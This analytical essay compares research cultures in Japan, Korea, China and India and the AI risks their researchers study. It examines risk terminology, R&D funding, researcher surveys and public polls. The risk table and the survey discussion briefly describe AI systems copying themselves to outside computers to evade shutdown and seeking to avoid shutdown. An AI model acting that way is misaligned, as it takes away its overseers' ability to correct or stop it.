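# National research cultures and which AI risks get studied in Japan, Korea, China and India

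## The four research systems and their words for AI risk

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, whether it comes from error, misuse or the system's own behaviour. Researchers in Japan, China, India and South Korea (hereafter Korea) all do this work, but they divide their effort differently among these harms, and risks that attract no funding mostly don't get studied.

Much of the difference comes from research culture, meaning the funders, host institutions, rewards and shared assumptions that steer what a country's researchers work on. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, uses the term more narrowly in *Research culture*, to cover the behaviours, values, expectations, attitudes and norms of research communities. A comparison between countries also has to include funding and institutions. A doctoral student in Seoul who wants to study whether AI models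 deceive their users needs a supervisor, a grant and a journal that will publish the paper, and norms alone don't provide these. Research culture also differs from national culture in the sense of religion or tradition, because a ministry can change it within a few years by opening a funding programme.

### Five families of risk

| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical harm | The way people use AI hurts others or society | A hiring tool ranks women lower; a flood of fake news; lost jobs |
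| Reliability failures | The system makes mistakes | A chatbot invents a drug dose |
| AI security | An attacker breaks into or corrupts an AI system, or attacks society with the help of AI | Someone plants false records in the training data |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately does harm with AI | Fraud with a cloned voice; help with building a weapon |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system | A system copies itself to outside computers and evades shutdown |

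The families overlap. When criminals use an AI model to run a cyberattack, the attack is misuse, and defending against it is a matter of AI security. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, is most relevant to loss of control, though a badly aligned system can also be merely unreliable. Catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, and it can arise in several families.

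Other authors divide AI risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries, uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. It places both reliability and loss of control under malfunctions. Its scope is narrower than the year before and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave a similar list in an interview with Pekingnology, a newsletter on China: misuse, loss of control (in his view the most concerning) and systemic risk. Three categories are too coarse for comparing the four countries. A laboratory that tests chatbots for factual errors and one that studies whether models resist shutdown would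 both count as working on malfunctions, and most work on bias would not count at all.

### Who does the research and who pays

National statistics on research and development (R&D) cover every field, so they describe the system in which AI researchers work but contain little about AI itself.

China spent over 3.92 trillion yuan on R&D in 2025, or 2.8% of its gross domestic product (GDP), according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich economies, puts both China and the United States at about $1 trillion for 2024 after adjusting for price differences, but at market exchange rates China's total is only half the American one. Companies have long accounted for more than 75% of China's spending, according to its State Council (2025). Those working on AI include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance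 and DeepSeek. China's AI research system also includes universities such as Tsinghua and Peking, and state-backed laboratories and think tanks in Beijing and Shanghai, several of which also study AI risk.

Korea spends 5.1% of GDP on R&D, the second-highest share in the OECD after Israel. Business accounts for 79% of the total, according to India's Economic Survey, as cited in *India's R&D spend at 0.6% of GDP* (Dhar, 2026). The large AI developers belong to established business groups and internet companies, including LG and Naver, which both reviewed drafts for Bengio and colleagues. The science ministry funds much of the remaining work at universities such as KAIST and at state research institutes, one of which houses Korea AISI, the country's safety institute.

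Japan spent a record 23.79 trillion yen on R&D in fiscal 2024, or 3.70% of GDP, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Summary of the results of the 2025 Survey of Research and Development*. Companies spent 17.43 trillion of that, about 73%. AI research is done by firms such as NTT and Preferred Networks, by universities, and by two big state organisations, RIKEN (under the education and science ministry) and AIST (under the industry ministry). Japan's AI safety institute, J-AISI, is part of a government technology agency.

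India's research system is smaller, and the state plays a larger part in it. *Research and Development Statistics At a Glance 2025-26* (2026), from India's Department of Science and Technology, puts R&D at 0.84% of GDP in 2023-24, up from 0.64% three years before. The government sector, which includes public universities and state-owned firms, accounted for 48.2% of R&D and private industry for 45.2%. Multinationals made up 71.3% of business R&D, and 266 of the 390 counted were Indian. Information technology took 7.9% of industrial R&D, against 32.6% for transport. Among the twelve main central science agencies, the defence research organisation spent 32.7% of the total and the electronics and IT ministry, which runs AI policy, spent 2.7%. Academic AI research centres on the Indian Institute of Science and the Indian Institutes of Technology, and Google and Microsoft run laboratories in the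 country.

The United States, the point of comparison, has a distinct community of AI safety researchers who work in nonprofits, university groups and the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Private philanthropy funds much of the work outside the companies. This community also coined or spread much of the field's English vocabulary, including "alignment".

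### One word for safety and security

In Chinese, *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026, Wuhan University) separates the two by the direction of the harm. Safety work keeps a system from harming its surroundings, and security work protects the system from threats in those surroundings. In Zhao's main example, the developer of a self-driving car claims to have countermeasures for every dangerous situation its engineers identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on remote software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This security breach defeats the developer's safety claim. If the review documents call both problems *anquan*, reviewers may check only whether the engineers' list of hazards is complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers.

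According to Zhao, Chinese researchers have no easy and stable way to mark the difference between safety and security in titles, keywords and forms, so they must explain it each time. Zhao does not suggest that they fail to understand it. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the usual Chinese translation of the name stayed the same. Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保) for security and keeping *anquan* for safety. Zhao grants that the strongest objection is that laws and standards have fixed the old usage, and would therefore leave official names alone and start with new papers and textbooks.

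Context often settles what *anquan* means. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, points out that the word plainly means safety in discussion of the international AI safety summits. Within China, it also recalls the balance between development and security, a central theme of Xi Jinping's. Accordingly, the body that China presented in 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, while its Chinese name puts development first and translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

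Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, counts of words or papers are hard to interpret. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of the word networks in American, European and Chinese AI policy texts, found *anquan* 196 times in the Chinese texts. It topped the study's table of central terms, even though "artificial intelligence" occurred 371 times. The table translates *anquan* as "safety", but some of the 196 uses may well concern hackers or national security, and the total doesn't separate them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, finds that Chinese discussion of extreme risks also blurs the two meanings. The translator Jeffrey Ding uses both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, his partial translation of a report by a state-linked think tank. Both are needed in this case, since someone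 from the Ministry of Public Security co-wrote the report and its list of risks includes failures of "value alignment".

Two readers of Chinese policy disagree about what *anquan* meant in a pledge that the main Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The English version called the pledge's subject "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), objected that a national standard drafted in the same period under the same word lists 31 risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" first, among them undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to that standard. Colville is right that the pledge alone proves little about shared priorities, but also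 grants that some of the standard's risks match international ones. An earlier Chinese standard for generative AI, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, lists algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as well as political content. Both readings can be right, because *anquan* can cover both catastrophic risk and political content. Political censorship, however, fits none of the five families, and counting it as AI safety would inflate the Chinese figures.

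Korean and Japanese borrowed the same two characters, as *anjeon* and *anzen*, but use them mainly to mean safety. For security, Korean uses *boan* for computers and information and *anbo* for the nation, while Japanese engineers borrow the English word as *sekyuriti*. The distinction is less clear in Japanese politics, where the term for national security, *anzen hosho*, contains *anzen*. Korea AISI has *anjeon* in its name, while J-AISI's name uses the English word "safety" written in Japanese script.

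Indian policy documents appear in English, and their usual phrase is "safe and trusted AI", which is also the name of one strand of the government's IndiaAI Mission. It is close to "trustworthy AI", the umbrella term in policy elsewhere for AI that is reliable, fair, explainable and secure. Because the documents need no translation, a foreign reader can easily miss a difference in emphasis. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. He also mentions tests for dangerous capabilities, so he includes frontier risks alongside concerns that many American safety researchers would consider development policy.

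### "Loss of control" in Chinese

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military-law scholar Li Qiang, finds no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. Writers generally treat the term as the opposite of control and don't define it further. The paper is part of a glossary of AI risk that the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua has been working on since early 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the work came out of an unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich that February. The two sides put forward 20 terms, and each wrote its own definitions of nine.

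Li then proposes a definition: an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives that humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This is very broad, because either condition is enough. A translation program that garbles a contract meets the first, even though its owner can switch it off at any moment; in the five families that is a reliability failure. The entry also includes "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, a phrase from an official Chinese framework on AI risk. There the knowledge escapes control, since terrorists might obtain it through an AI model, and that is misuse. So when a Chinese document warns of *shikong*, the reader has to check what is out of control and who has lost control of it.

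Li also suggests borrowing from international law, which uses two tests of a state's control over an armed group to decide when the state is responsible for what the group did. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" if it gave direct orders for the particular acts. The analogy helps less with the separate question of whether people could still stop an AI system.

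The glossary prints Chinese and English side by side, and in two sentences the English changes the meaning of the Chinese. One Chinese sentence calls for strict prevention of *shikong fengxian*, "loss-of-control risks", that threaten human survival. The English version has "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any danger that nobody has yet dealt with, including a pandemic. The passage's heading does include the words "loss of control", so the mistranslation misleads mainly when someone quotes the sentence alone. The other Chinese sentence warns that extremists could acquire weapons knowledge if management is not effective. The English begins "Without insufficient management", which literally means that the danger arises when management is good enough.

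### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys record what researchers say they believe. Stating a belief takes little effort, and the answers depend on the wording and on who replies. A Chinese questionnaire about *anquan*, for example, may get answers about data theft. Counts of papers measure finished work that an editor or conference accepted. They leave out much of what companies do privately, which is a large gap in countries where business accounts for around three quarters of R&D.

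Budgets are better evidence of priorities, because money allocated to one topic can't go to another, but published budgets rarely separate safety from AI in general. Official risk lists show what a government intends. A ministry can name a risk without funding research on it, though a list that companies must follow will still influence what their engineers do. Tests show what people measure in practice once they have a model, but they favour whatever is easy to measure. Institutional histories and records of international meetings show who was given which task and who attended, but seldom why somebody stayed away. Where these sources disagree, spending and tests deserve more weight than surveys and lists, since they take more resources to produce.

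English-language samples distort all of them. An English questionnaire reaches the researchers who publish at international conferences, and a paper count limited to English leaves out domestic journals. Budget documents and calls for proposals often exist only in the national language, and foreign readers may see an official list in a translation like the glossary's. Safety tests in English can miss failures that appear only in Korean or Hindi. India is a partial exception because its policy and much of its science are in English, but most Indians use other languages.

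People who read only English sources may conclude that a country has no debate on AI risk. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticizes readers without Chinese for assuming this about China. A sample of the researchers who do write in English will also tend to make a country's concerns look more American than they are, because these researchers are probably the ones who follow the American debate most closely. Attention is also uneven, with people in China following the American safety discussion more closely than Americans follow China's. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, notes from an American podcaster's trip, describes a large Chinese technology company where an AI agent reads the American discussion every day and files a report on it. No American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at a leading Chinese university.

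## What surveys of AI researchers show

Two research teams have each surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the risks of AI, with results that appear to conflict. In one survey, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. In the other, only about 3% named such a catastrophe as their greatest worry. Neither team set out to compare countries, so their data on Japan, Korea, China and India are fragmentary. Two smaller studies, a set of interviews and a poll of students in Beijing, add a little about China.

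### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague about the topic, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply.

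Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. The second question added a limit of 100 years, and the median was also 5%. The third asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Respondents apparently found the outcome easier to imagine when the question mentioned a cause.

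Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction, and those with one from North America or Europe gave 5%. Changing only the wording of the question produced a gap at least as large. The gap between regions disappears in another question from the same survey, in which respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). The table shows the median probability for each effect.

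| First degree from | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because each figure is the median for that effect alone. The Asian group's median for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was 5%, the same as everyone else's, but its median for extremely good outcomes was higher. Most of the whole sample (64%) gave some probability to both extremes. The gap on the extinction question may be partly due to round numbers. When most people answer 1, 5, 10 or 20, a few different answers near the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%.

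The regional difference in expected timing is more robust. In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with Asian first degrees expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with North American ones. In 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. This may explain part of the Asian pattern, since people who think very powerful machines are close have more reason to take both extreme outcomes seriously, but that is a conjecture. People with Asian first degrees were only 84% as likely as average to respond, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts infers that a perfectly representative sample would have given somewhat earlier dates and higher estimates of risk.

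All of these answers are now dated. The 2023 respondents thought AI would need 22 years to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, a forecast that later developments have made obsolete. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they don't seem to have been published. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has more recent forecasts, from the eighth round of a panel that began in the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

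### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London (UCL), argue that AI Impacts was wrong to ask researchers for probabilities. They say this treats researchers as forecasters, hides how unsure they are and leaves no room for other concerns. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let researchers reply in their own words.

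The team collected the names of everyone who had written one of 43,325 AI-related papers on a public preprint server since 2020, and invited a random 99,516 of them to take part without payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it; the analysis uses 4,260 of these. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only people whose answers were analysed. Both figures are well below 15%, and O’Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. The first results came out in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and the opinions were more than a year and a half old when the paper appeared in March 2026.

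3,718 people wrote about their main worry. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The next table places the clearest categories in the five families of risk.

| Family | UCL categories and their share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sociotechnical harm | Misinformation 8.8%; jobs 7.1%; bias 4.5%; privacy 4.0%; inequality 3.8% |
| Reliability failures | Performance, including invented facts, 4.0% |
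| AI security | Security 1.2% |
| Misuse | Malicious use 10.6%; fraud 0.9% |
| Loss of control | Alignment and control 4.0%; existential risk 3.4%; disempowerment 1.0% |

The team's second-largest category, "misuse" (9.9%), is missing from the table because its meaning is unclear. The team defines it as incorrect or inappropriate use, which sounds like carelessness, but its example answer warns of a powerful tool in the wrong hands. Karanam, the team's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents gave details of the misuse they had in mind. Other categories, such as hype (5.1%) and the public's poor understanding of the technology (5.4%), concern the debate about AI more than any harm from it.

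O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety researchers' focus on distant and speculative dangers. Karanam agrees that extinction is a minor theme in the answers but concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group wrote about control or alignment. The categories in the loss-of-control row add up to 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one, which is about the same share as named misinformation. The 3% figure therefore understates concern about loss of control, although misuse and sociotechnical harm still rank well above it.

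Researchers' main worries vary partly with their beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that the questionnaire left undefined but that usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual work. Among respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. If researchers in one country doubt AGI more than those in another, they will probably also name loss of control less often. Anyone who compares countries without accounting for this could mistake a view about technology for an attitude to risk.

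O'Donovan and colleagues compare men with women, companies with universities and believers in AGI with sceptics. Their only comparison by country was to check whether researchers in Britain differed markedly from the rest, because they use British opinion polls for comparison, and they found no substantial differences. Of the 3,765 people who named the country they work in, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% (about 300 people) in China. Of the 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries, 60% worked in China or India, so subtracting those in China leaves roughly 130 in India. Japan and Korea are high-income countries, so they are not in that group, and the paper has no number for either.

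These samples are too small to show much about rare answers. At the overall rate of 3.4%, about ten respondents in China and four in India would have named existential risk, so a handful of people could double or halve the national figure. But if the 300 respondents in China were typical of their colleagues, the share who named misinformation, a common answer, would be accurate to within about three percentage points. That is good enough for a rough comparison with the 940 or so respondents in the United States.

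### How the question shapes the answer

The two headline results can both be true. If a hundred researchers in Seoul each think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and are nearly certain that faked videos will distort the next election, they would all answer 5% when asked for the probability of extinction. But when asked what worries them most, they would all name faked videos, because that harm is close and almost certain, and none would name extinction. A question about the top worry doesn't show how close extinction came to being chosen. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% may still name it first because nothing else would be as bad.

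AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern, behind scenarios including inequality and bias. So researchers from the population that gave extinction a median probability of 5% also put more everyday harms first, much as the UCL respondents did.

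Estimates of existential risk from AI can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording and format. The estimates fell sharply when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, with ranges to choose from instead of a blank for a number. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The format may have affected the answers, but it is unclear by how much, because the audience had chosen to attend, the question contained an extra qualification, and more than two years had passed since the original survey.

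Several AI researchers have objected to the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part partly because some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would come about. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the six venues the survey drew from leave out the main AI ethics conferences. Her objection matters most for comparing research priorities, because researchers who specialise in sociotechnical harm are more likely to publish at those conferences.

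AI Impacts replies that the result did not come from worried people, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of a biased sample but a weaker one to Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents carry out a careful analysis, since a person who has hardly considered extinction may type a small round number. The figures are better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the possibility of extinction than of how likely they think it is.

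Survey results can be compared between countries only if the surveys ask the same question. If one survey asked Japanese researchers for their top worry and another asked Indian researchers for a probability, the results would look very different even if the two groups agreed on everything. Translation can also distort comparisons. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security".

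### Second-hand reports from China

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on long interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 of the 182 people invited. Eleven worked or had worked at one of five companies that the study counts as frontier developers, all American or American-owned. The interviews were mainly about the "intelligence explosion", a scenario in which AI systems develop better AI systems, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

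Participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The only one quoted on this is a professor from China, who said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't believe it is possible, and that Chinese AI companies think about applications and making money. Weibo users are not a sample of researchers, and Field and colleagues call their international evidence speculative. The professor, however, takes the scenario seriously, and elsewhere in the interview expects companies to remove humans from AI research "by all means" and researchers to become irrelevant.

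The scepticism is also probably not particular to China. Participants reported similar attitudes in Germany and Britain, and the clearest divide in the study is between frontier companies and universities. Staff at the companies regularly discuss the scenario, and their managers encourage it, while one interviewee said that an academic who raises it risks looking like a crackpot. If most of the Chinese researchers the participants know work at universities or at firms that sell applications, the rewards and shared assumptions of their workplaces could account for much of their doubt, and may matter more than nationality.

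Exposure to safety research may matter too. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 survey responses. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as avoiding shutdown. Respondents who knew least about such concepts were also least concerned about catastrophic risk. Field concludes that explaining the concepts better would help, but the influence could run the other way, since people who worry about a danger tend to read about it. The sample was mostly NeurIPS authors, plus safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, and it can't show whether familiarity differs between countries.

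### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

The best of these sources for views collected inside China and in Chinese is a poll of students. For *Survey*, an article in China Brief, Corvino and Li (2024) polled 1,028 students in April 2024, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant up to 20 yuan ($2.80). They had no list of invited people, so no response rate can be calculated. The students came from across the two universities, so few may ever do AI research, although many graduates go on to influential positions.

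Some 80% of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm. A worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems was opposed by 43% and supported by 35%. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a near-identical question, so the ranking is little evidence of a distinctively Chinese view.

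Another question seemed to produce the opposite result. When the students were asked which AI risks concerned them most, surveillance or loss of privacy came first, with 27% of first choices, and existential risk came second. Misinformation moved ahead of existential risk when Corvino and Li also counted lower choices. The results probably differ because the questions offered different alternatives. Nuclear war and pandemics are strong competitors for likeliest cause of extinction, but they don't appear in a list of AI risks. Counting only first choices also favours a topic with a committed minority, so the 17% who see a threat to humanity may have been enough to put existential risk second.

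About 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% rejected the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. These two results need more caution than the others because both majority views match official policy and participants had to give an account name on the messaging app WeChat to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that some students may have given the answers they thought safe. However, surveillance was prominent among the students' worries, which suggests that they did not always do so.

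Corvino and Li also mention an earlier poll of students and scholars in AI-related fields by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing organisation led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It asked about "strong AI", meaning human-level and more capable systems. In the 2023 results, 76% thought strong AI achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. AI Impacts, by contrast, found that researchers with Asian degrees expect very capable machines earlier than others do, and its whole sample gave such machines an even chance of arriving by 2047. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys used different definitions. They may also have reached different people, since AI Impacts surveyed only authors at leading international venues.

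### From "Asia" to four countries

The AI Impacts figure for Asia covers everyone with a first degree from the continent, including people from Singapore, Iran or Vietnam, so it does not describe any of the four countries individually. If one country supplied most of the group, its graduates largely determined the median. Place of first degree is also a poor guide to place of work. A graduate of an Indian Institute of Technology who now works for Google in California counts as Asian in the AI Impacts results but as American in the UCL results. The 10% median could therefore partly reflect opinion and research culture in American laboratories.

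Neither team's paper has separate results for researchers in Japan, Korea or India, and the UCL questionnaire was available only in English. There is somewhat more evidence for China, but the student poll covers two universities in one city, and the interviews contain one professor's impressions. This evidence is not enough to rank the four countries by how much their researchers worry about catastrophic risk.

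Concern about extinction does not appear to be confined to researchers trained in the West, contrary to a common assumption. Researchers with Asian first degrees gave extinction at least as much weight as their colleagues did on both of the AI Impacts questions, and they expected very capable AI sooner. If few people in the four countries turn out to work on loss of control, indifference among researchers is not the obvious explanation, and the topics that employers and funders support should be examined.

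## Public attitudes and the argument from national culture

People often explain national differences in AI research by culture. They argue that religion, philosophy and fiction make Asian societies less afraid of AI than Western ones, and that Asian researchers therefore tend to study risks other than loss of control. This argument requires that culture shapes public attitudes to AI and that those attitudes shape what researchers study. Pollsters have collected a lot of evidence on public attitudes, but hardly anyone has studied how they affect research, and funding is a strong rival explanation for researchers' choices.

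### Companion robots and harmony

The best-known version of the argument concerns Japan. In *Animism, Rinri, Modernization* (2007), Naho Kitano traces Japanese acceptance of robots to the Shinto belief that spirits live in natural objects and even in tools. Other writers point to fiction. Astro Boy, the robot hero of a Japanese comic that began in 1952, protects people, while the robots in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", kill almost everyone. Such stories could plausibly affect attitudes to AI, because people who have never encountered a very powerful AI system have little else to base their views on.

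For China, the argument usually draws on Confucian ideas of harmony. Bing Song, who edited the essay collection *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't set humans above the rest of nature, and sees this as one reason AI has caused less panic there. Drawing on social psychology, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* that individualist Germans will worry about privacy and autonomy, while collectivist Chinese, who put more weight on social harmony, may welcome AI that serves the common good.

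Some Chinese researchers describe themselves in cultural terms too. Wu, Wang and Pan (2017), in *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence*, credit Chinese pragmatism for the country's skill at turning Western AI science into working engineering. This pragmatism evidently did not rule out worries about control, since they also report that Yu Kai, formerly of Baidu, thought AI would become evil if humans took no control of it, and that Li Qingcheng, a professor at Nankai University, did not trust Asimov's laws of robotics to restrain robots.

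Scholars who tested the Japanese version of this argument found little support for it. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries about their negative attitudes to robots. They expected the Japanese to be especially positive but found that they weren't, and the Americans were the least negative. In *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using tests of unconscious association as well as direct questions. Both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. Selma Šabanović, in *Inventing Japan's "Robotics Culture"* (2014), argues that Japanese roboticists helped create the image of a robot-loving nation by choosing traditions that suited their work. If she is right, the stereotype used to explain Japanese robotics research came partly from that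 research.

### Do Japan, Korea and China resemble one another?

Polls show large differences in public attitudes between Japan, Korea and China, even though the three countries share a long Confucian and Buddhist inheritance. If tradition drove these attitudes, they should be fairly similar.

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, relies heavily on an Ipsos online survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Ipsos (2025) published the results for Japan, Korea and India but left out China's, which it supplied to Stanford. The magazine Asterisk, citing the AI Index, gives the Chinese figure as more than 85%. The last column of the table comes from a Pew Research Center poll, which used nationally representative samples in 25 countries but did not cover China. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi,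 2025) reports its results.

| Country | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | AI makes me nervous | I trust my government to regulate AI | More concerned than excited (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | over 85% | under 50% | no figure | not polled |
| Korea | 67% | 40% | 46% | 16% |
| India | 67% | 65% | 65% | 19% |
| Japan | 48% | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| United States | 42% | 64% | 31% | 50% |

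Japan's figure on benefits is six points from that of the United States and more than 37 points from China's. Korea has the same figure as India, which has no Confucian tradition. Ipsos' *The AI Enigma* (2025), a commentary on the survey for Indian readers, groups Japan with Europe as neither very nervous nor very excited.

Only Japan's low nervousness about AI fits the story of the friendly robot, and it may simply reflect how Japanese respondents answer surveys. They agreed less than others with many kinds of statements. For example, 41% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, and 66% said that products should disclose their use of AI, both the lowest figures in the survey. People who are reluctant to agree with any statement will also appear less nervous. Pew's question avoids this problem by asking people to choose between feelings, though it offers a middle answer, which 55%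 of Japanese respondents chose. Another 28% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. In Korea, 16% were mainly concerned and 22% mainly excited.

A defender of the cultural explanation could point out that Japan, Korea and China each have their own culture, and that Shinto is Japanese. However, if the Shinto argument were right, Japan would be the most positive of the four countries about AI, but it is the least positive about AI's benefits. And if any difference between countries counts as cultural, no poll could contradict the explanation.

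The Indian results depend on who answers. Ipsos (2026) warns that its Indian respondents are more urban and of higher social class than the population. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI; about a quarter gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement. The questions also differ. Ipsos let people agree that AI made them both nervous and excited, and 65% of Indians agreed with each. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a separate survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, found that 22% of Indians think the risks outweigh the benefits, close to the 24% in the Ipsos survey who disagreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Few Indians therefore reject AI, but the polls don't establish how many worry about it.

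Public opinion about AI also changes faster than national tradition does. The share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, after falling by seven the year before. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points in Germany and nine in China. Some of this is probably noise. Tradition could still influence a country's usual level of enthusiasm, but something else must account for changes this large.

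Ipsos found that a country's median age did not explain its enthusiasm for AI. Ipsos favors an economic explanation, because people in the most positive countries were much more likely to think that AI would improve their economy. This is only a correlation, and people who like AI for other reasons may expect more from it.

People in China, Korea and India also worry about losing their jobs to AI at least as much as Americans do. S&P Global (2026) found that about half of adult internet users in China and the United States think AI might replace their jobs, as do two-thirds in Korea and India. In the latest AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) reports that 74% of Koreans are excited about AI, but 55% expect it to make the job market worse and only 14% expect an improvement. The excitement figure alone is therefore a poor guide to what Koreans might want researchers to study.

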